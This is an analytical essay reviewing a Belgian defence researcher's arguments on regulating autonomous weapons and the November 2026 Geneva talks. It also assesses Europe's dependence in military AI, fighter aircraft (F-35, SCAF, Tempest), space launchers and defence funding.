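A treaty can set limits on something that varies by degree, as autonomy does. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with missile range in 1987, when they banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Autonomy is harder to inspect than range, though. A software update could allow a drone to attack without an operator's approval, and the drone would look exactly the same. De Neve argues in the study that arms control requires very precise technical data, which states share only in part. This is a good reason to doubt a treaty that depends on counting weapons, but a weaker objection to rules on how armies may use them.

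### The danger of regulating too early

In the 2021 study, De Neve argues that a moratorium could make matters worse. Companies might speed up their projects so that autonomous weapons became normal before any law restrained them. States might hide their research, or claim that a new weapon no longer matched the moratorium's criteria. He says something similar happened to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose provisions fitted neither the alliances nor the weapons that followed the Cold War.

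His historical analogy is the London Naval Conference of 1930, which he writes was meant to reduce the fleets of the European powers but instead exposed their unwillingness to compromise and encouraged them to insist on force levels that would be hard to cut later. The example is weaker than he suggests. He describes a dispute between France on one side and Germany and Italy on the other, but Germany did not take part. France and Italy did fail to settle their rivalry, but Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines that lasted until the end of 1936. A similar partial agreement in Geneva would be a considerable success.

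In the interview, De Neve himself mentions the best counterexample, laser weapons designed to blind people. States banned them in 1995, after tests but before any army had used them in battle, under the same convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. He answers that a state can still ignore the ban whenever it likes, and he points to the growing number of governments that question the Ottawa Convention on mines. But a state can ignore existing humanitarian law just as easily, and De Neve relies on that law when he argues that a new treaty is unnecessary.

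He also objects that lawyers would have to start again each time the technology changed radically. This is a fair objection to a treaty that names particular algorithms, but it would not apply to a short rule about human decisions, which could outlast many generations of software.

### What existing law leaves open

De Neve holds that existing law is enough because a state is responsible for every weapon it uses, with or without AI. If something went wrong, the state would be liable first, and its officials would then settle among themselves who had given up control or made the wrong decision. He treats the difficulty of prosecuting a state as a separate problem, about whether international law works at all.

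Naessens, an air force lieutenant colonel and a member of the Belgian negotiating team in Geneva, starts from a similar position. Belgium holds that any use of an autonomous weapon falls under the ordinary chain of command, so superiors must prevent violations and answer for those they knew or should have known about. The difficulty, he explains, is that individuals are criminally liable when they knowingly take part in a violation. A munition with a good test record might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier when the commander did not know it would, the programmer never saw the battlefield, and the manufacturer met its contract. The state may then owe compensation, but possibly nobody has committed a crime.

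New rules could narrow this gap by specifying what the commander must do before releasing the weapon. If the law limited how long such a weapon may search, over what area and for which kinds of target, an officer who released it over a town for six hours would break a clear rule, whatever the software did afterwards. The Red Cross committee recommended such limits in its May 2021 position. It also recommended bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and on using autonomous weapons against people.

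De Neve stresses Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. In Belgium, a legal commission does this and advises the chief of defence. But Naessens notes that a system that keeps learning may later behave in ways the reviewers never saw. The United States and Israel, which both make advanced autonomous weapons, have not ratified the protocol, so it does not bind them. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy, but each state judges its own weapons and rarely publishes the result.

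In the 2021 study, De Neve also reports the argument that machines might respect the law better than soldiers do, because a robot could move closer to a target than a soldier would dare and would not shoot out of fear. Under a test inspired by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, a robot qualifies if it obeys humanitarian law at least as well as a human in the same conditions. De Neve is interested but unconvinced. In many wars, much of the population carries weapons without being fighters, and combatants drive the same vehicles as everybody else. Enemies also adapt, so a robot could pass a thousand test scenes and then meet an opponent who had worked out what it looks for.

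His caution here undercuts his claim that the law needs nothing new. If nobody yet knows how to certify that a weapon can tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, a general duty to make that distinction gives engineers and commanders little guidance.

De Neve insists that the debate should keep law and ethics apart. Humanitarian law does not expressly forbid machines from killing, and the objection that such a death violates human dignity is an ethical one. But he also accepts that ethics can and should help to form and interpret the law. The campaigners are asking for roughly that, so the distinction shows only that they want to change the law, which they would readily admit.

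### A treaty in speech, a code in writing

De Neve told Quoibion that a special legal regime for military AI would be useless and that it was an illusion to think anyone could negotiate one now. He said states had abandoned the old arms control treaties, let them lapse or stopped respecting their inspections, and had gone back to a plain balance of power. He saw no reason why they would make an exception for AI. In his view, the superpowers reached nuclear agreements only after they had come close to nuclear war and knew what the weapons could do, and nobody yet knows what autonomous weapons can do. He said he felt sorry for his colleagues at the foreign ministry, who have to sit through the same long discussion every year.

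His publications are more hopeful. Besides proposing the nuclear code of conduct, he calls for regulation in his e-Note 52. The 2021 study proposes a rule for autonomous weapons, under which a human should make a precise decision, specific to the circumstances, as shortly before the strike as possible. De Neve calls this disconcertingly simple, but adds that it is a legal answer to a mainly political problem.

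De Neve can call a treaty on autonomous weapons illusory and still support a nuclear code, partly because governments can adopt a code without ratification or inspections, which makes it easier to achieve than a treaty. Nuclear weapons are also a special case because, as he notes in the study, they have their own legal and ethical framework.

De Neve cannot easily call new rules useless. If existing law covers everything, a code could only spell out what the law requires in practice, and a treaty could do that too. His proposed rule would also change a good deal. It would prohibit using a Harpy against a radar that no person had chosen, and depending on how strictly lawyers read "immediately", it might restrict automatic missile defence. It comes close to the "meaningful human control" that Belgium, Germany and the Red Cross demand. He therefore seems to disagree with the campaigners mostly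 about whether governments will agree to such a rule, and much less about its content.

### The Geneva talks in November 2026

Belgium has moved towards the treaty that De Neve considers out of reach. At the end of 2025, Naessens said cautiously that Belgium was "not closing the door" to a widely supported process that might lead to a ban or regulation. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Belgium then joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing formal negotiations before the convention's review conference in November 2026. A foreign ministry official who works on landmines told Quoibion that the defence ministry, De Neve's own, tends to take the lead on Belgium's position on autonomous weapons.

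The proposal had wide support. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, it was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected even to that. At about 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, "negotiate" was replaced with "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed.

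Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the ABC News report also describes Russia and the United States as wanting fewer restrictions. States now have until 2028 to work out a possible agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that it could be seen less favourably.

De Neve's forecast has held up well so far. His account of the politics also fits, because two great powers refused to accept limits on themselves while most other states were willing to. His argument that nobody can regulate a technology before it matures explains less. Negotiators argued over whether new rules should go beyond existing law, but in the final hours they were deadlocked over whether to negotiate at all.

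Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one among themselves outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after a review conference failed to agree on one in 1996, and the Ottawa Convention followed a year later. Belgium had already passed its own ban in 1995. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, and De Neve could fairly point to the countries that have turned against the Ottawa Convention since Russia invaded Ukraine. But more than 150 states still belong to it, and it has kept many armies from buying mines.

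## Europe's defence technology and its dependence on others

Belgium cannot build a fighter aircraft or a space rocket alone, and De Neve has written for years about why Europeans find it hard to build them together. They want technological sovereignty, the ability to develop, obtain and use key technologies without depending on a foreign state or company.

### The race and its leaders

In the interview, De Neve says that states have been in a permanent arms race since 1945, but that private companies now increasingly drive it, with products they design for civilian customers and armed forces later adapt. The old powers also now have more rivals, as China has caught up and works at the forefront of AI, and South Korea and Taiwan have joined the race. He says the United States fears losing momentum and Europe has already lost it.

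Chapter V of the 2021 study describes how American planners have reacted whenever they thought they were losing their lead. In the 1950s they made up for weaker conventional forces with nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s they turned to computers, networks and precision weapons, which later inspired the revolution in military affairs. A third "offset strategy", under Barack Obama, relied heavily on AI. China's army first modelled its thinking about AI on this American plan, and only later developed its own.

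De Neve expected the United States and China to dominate AI together, at least for a while. A company with the most data and computing power can train the best systems, then adapt them to new tasks more cheaply than a newcomer can build one from scratch. His forecast has held up well, as in 2026 the strongest general-purpose models are American and the best ones that anyone can download are Chinese.

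His figures for public spending are less reliable. He reports 1.5 billion euros over five years for France, 3 billion for Germany up to 2025, a billion pounds for Britain and a national plan of 148 billion dollars for China. But two pages earlier he describes almost the same Chinese sum as the value that China wants its domestic AI market to reach by 2030. The earlier description is the right one, so the Chinese figure cannot be compared with a European research budget.

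China also had weaknesses. De Neve counted 39,000 Chinese AI specialists against 78,000 American ones and noted that China depended on American graphics processors. Since October 2022 the United States has exploited this dependence by restricting exports of its most advanced chips.

De Neve thinks Europe started late and then split its effort into national programmes. Britain and France, the leaders, seemed to him more interested in competing than cooperating. His main example of a joint effort is the Human Brain Project, which originally aimed to reproduce the human brain on a supercomputer. The EU planned 1.2 billion euros for it over ten years. About 800 scientists soon signed an open letter criticising its management and direction, and De Neve shares the critics' view that it started delivering computing products before anyone understood the brain. The project had little to do with defence,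 and De Neve admits that one project cannot represent all European research.

### Data and the F-35

De Neve considers data the weakest part of Europe's position. American and Chinese companies control most of what Europeans exchange online, so Europe exports more data than it collects. He cites a 2013 French Senate report that warned of a "digital colony". He also cites the essayist Laurent Alexandre, who compares France to a developing country because France exports its mathematicians, engineers and data as raw materials, then buys back the finished technology.

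This describes consumer services well, but it explains less about weapons. Records of online purchases don't help train a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. European armies already own much of the data such a system needs, but they have trouble sharing it. The shortage of computing power may be more serious. The study gave 2022 or 2023 as the expected date for a European supercomputer capable of a billion billion operations a second. Europe's first, JUPITER in Germany, reached that speed in 2025, using processors from the American company Nvidia.

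The F-35, the American fighter that Belgium and many of its allies have bought, is a much better example because the data are military. De Neve explains in the interview that its software system, ODIN, updates the aircraft's code and also collects information about its missions. The buyers cannot inspect the system. He says the Americans take these data back to the United States to train the AI and supercomputers that will help them design their next fighter, the F-47. In exchange, the buyers are supposed to get American protection in a crisis, but he suspects they may soon lose that protection.

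*Next-Generation Air Dominance (NGAD)* (De Neve, 2021) discusses the US programme that later produced the F-47. It describes the US Air Force's plan to build a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the aircraft whose behaviour engineers can simulate before they build the real one. The Air Force wanted a twin because checking the code takes up 75 to 90 per cent of the software budget for a modern combat aircraft. Computers were not yet powerful enough for a complete twin, so the Air Force considered using F-35 data to improve simpler models in the meantime.

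From this De Neve inferred that data from exported aircraft would help too, and that the buyers would not always realise it. In 2021 he presented this as something one could reasonably think, but in the later interview he stated it as fact without offering new evidence. He had also expected Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, to lead the new programme, but in March 2025 Donald Trump announced that Boeing had won it. The data would now have to reach a competitor, presumably through the Air Force, which is possible but would also need evidence.

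The note also repeats a projection that 20,000 programmers would need about 180 years to finish and check the new fighter's software. The projection extends the F-35's rate of progress in a straight line, and mostly shows how misleading that method can be.

Belgium would depend on the United States even if no F-35 data ever helped to design the F-47, because an air force that cannot inspect or change its aircraft's software needs the supplier's cooperation for as long as it flies them. Belgium chose the F-35 in 2018 over the Eurofighter, which was competing for the same order. About four and a half years later, it joined Europe's own fighter programme as an observer (Longuet, 2023, *Acquérir le F-35 et développer le Système de combat aérien du futur*). Technological backwardness therefore explains only part of Europe's dependence, since governments sometimes prefer the American product when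 a European one is for sale.

### The fighter that three countries could not share

That programme was SCAF, the future combat air system of France, Germany and Spain. It was meant to combine a new fighter with drones and a network linking them, and to replace the French Rafale and the German Eurofighter around 2040. AI was central to the plan. According to a French Senate report, the agreed requirements allowed for a fighter with a pilot on board or an "optionally" piloted one.

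De Neve (2019), in *SCAF*, was sceptical of the project only months after the three defence ministers signed their agreement at the Paris Air Show. The partners could not agree on a name for the aircraft. More seriously, France was to lead the fighter and Germany a new tank, so a dispute over one project could stop the other. The German company Rheinmetall was already blocking the tank because the French firm Nexter would hold about half of the project, while Rheinmetall and another German firm would get a quarter each.

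France and Germany also disagreed about exports. France wanted to sell the fighter abroad, but Germany was reluctant. De Neve noticed a contradiction in the publicity of Dassault, the French manufacturer. Dassault promised that the aircraft would give its owners an advantage, but it also wanted to sell the aircraft widely, which would shrink that advantage as more air forces acquired it.

De Neve attributed these disputes to the lack of a shared strategic project. Since the 1950s, economic cooperation in one area had drawn European states into cooperating in others, but he thought this had never happened in defence. In 2004, for instance, the French defence minister pushed Dassault and the European group EADS to combine their separate drone projects. The two companies were disagreeing by 2005, and France eventually bought American Reaper drones. Britain was also planning a rival fighter,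 Tempest. In *Combat Air Systems for the 21st Century*, Bellais (2020) likewise found that Europeans understood what was at stake but could not agree on a single project.

De Neve's doubts proved justified. *L'échec du SCAF ou l'imbroglio européen* (Santopinto, 2026), an opinion piece published in *Le Monde* in June 2026, discussed the partial abandonment of SCAF and the possibility that France and Germany would each try to develop such a system alone. The worst dispute of the preceding year had been between Dassault and Airbus over who would lead the work on the fighter. Since Airbus is the former EADS, the drone affair of 2004 was a closer precedent than the quarrel over the tank.

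Tempest is harder to fit into his explanation. Britain and Italy merged it with a Japanese project in 2022, and in 2025 companies from the three countries set up a joint venture in which each side holds a third. The three countries have no common defence policy, and Japan is far from the other two. Their aircraft may still fail, but they got further than the SCAF partners in agreeing who does what. Perhaps a fighter programme needs a clear division of work more than a shared strategic vision.

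### Rockets and the example of SpaceX

Europe had been more successful in space. Its Ariane rockets gave it independent access to orbit from around 1980 and a leading place in the commercial launch market. De Neve (2020), in *New Space*, examines how private American companies, especially Elon Musk's SpaceX, put this success at risk.

He explains their success with the idea of disruptive innovation, in which a company first sells something adequate and cheap to customers with modest needs, then improves it step by step until it can win over the established firms' demanding customers. This is almost the reverse of the great technical leap that people often take the term to mean. SpaceX started with a conventional, disposable rocket and made its first stage reusable later, practising the landings during commercial flights. It offered launches at about 30 per cent below the market average.

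European companies missed the threat partly because they did not need the early contracts. When NASA asked for a vehicle to resupply the International Space Station, Arianespace put in a half-hearted bid, while SpaceX needed the contract to survive.

Europe also spent much less. De Neve puts annual public spending on space at 123 dollars for each American, 38 for each French person and 20 for each German or Italian. But he thinks this gap explains less than how Europeans decided to build Ariane 6. Germany wanted to limit the technical risk by improving Ariane 5, while France wanted a new generation of rocket. In 2014 they compromised on a cheaper rocket that could not be reused.

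French nuclear weapons also influenced the design of Ariane 6, which gets much of its thrust from solid-fuel boosters. The same industry makes the solid-fuel missiles for France's nuclear submarines. De Neve goes too far in writing that current technology does not allow such boosters to be reused. NASA recovered the Space Shuttle's solid boosters from the sea and flew them again, although the Shuttle remained extremely expensive.

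De Neve calls the arguments against a reusable Ariane pretexts, but the argument that Europe had too little demand for launches is quite strong. Suppose a reusable rocket costs 2 billion euros to develop and saves 20 million per launch. It would pay for itself after 100 launches, which would take Ariane a decade at ten launches a year. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets more than 130 times in 2024 alone, mostly to carry its own Starlink satellites.

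De Neve seems to have moved in this direction himself. In *SpaceX and Disruptive Innovation* (2022), he doubts that the company's methods can inspire the European Space Agency. He stresses that SpaceX owes much of its rise to NASA and the Pentagon, and that its novelty lies more in management than in technology. It would be harder for Europe to match the funding SpaceX got from its customers than to copy its landing rocket.

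De Neve's warning about dependence came true when Europe was left without a heavy rocket of its own. Ariane 6 was due to fly in 2020 but first flew in July 2024, a year after the last Ariane 5. In between, Europe had to use SpaceX rockets from Florida to launch satellites for Galileo, the navigation system it had built to avoid depending on the American GPS.

### European money and emerging technologies

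De Neve says governments are now trying to take back the initiative from private companies. His main European example is the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development by companies and institutes from several member states. The fund's original budget for 2021 to 2027 was nearly 8 billion euros. De Neve evaluated some of the proposals in a recent round, and he says all of those applicants tried to use AI to improve what they offered.

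This is useful first-hand evidence, but mainly about the applicants. They know that evaluators like to see AI, so some will add it to a project that hardly needs it. A proposal can also promise AI that runs on American chips and builds on an American model. If every project includes AI, the Commission cannot use its presence to judge which ones would make Europe less dependent.

The Fund is also small. Member states spent about 13 billion euros on defence research and development in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency, while the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was roughly ten times as large. More money would help, although SCAF failed for other reasons.

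The conditions attached to the money may matter more. The Fund bars countries outside it from controlling or restricting the results. In 2025 the EU went further with a programme of 150 billion euros in defence loans, which requires that manufacturers of the most complex weapons be free to change the design without restrictions from a foreign state. This rule directly addresses the problem De Neve describes in the F-35, but only for weapons that governments buy with these loans.

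NATO and the EU use the label "emerging and disruptive technologies" for AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and other fields they expect to change defence. According to GRIP's *L'OTAN face à la compétition stratégique* (2025), NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept treats them as both a military advantage and a threat to critical infrastructure and supply chains. De Neve discusses the same technologies in *Edge of Tomorrow*. The institute's publication list, *Defence capabilities and technologies*, dates this note to January 2023, but January 2024 is more likely because the list places it between notes from June 2023 and late January 2024.

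De Neve stresses that quantum technology has both civilian and military uses. A quantum sensor, for example, might let cargo ships and warships navigate without satellites. He calls for more joint European and NATO work, and for rules to limit the technology's spread and misuse.

Joint work and limits on the spread of technology can hinder each other. Export controls usually favour the countries that already have the technology, and Europe is mostly a buyer of AI. De Neve explains in *New Space* that American rules already prevent China from launching satellites that contain American components. Similar rules on AI chips or quantum computers could leave Europeans dependent on Washington's permission. Europe would therefore gain more from rules on how armies use these technologies than from rules on who may have them.
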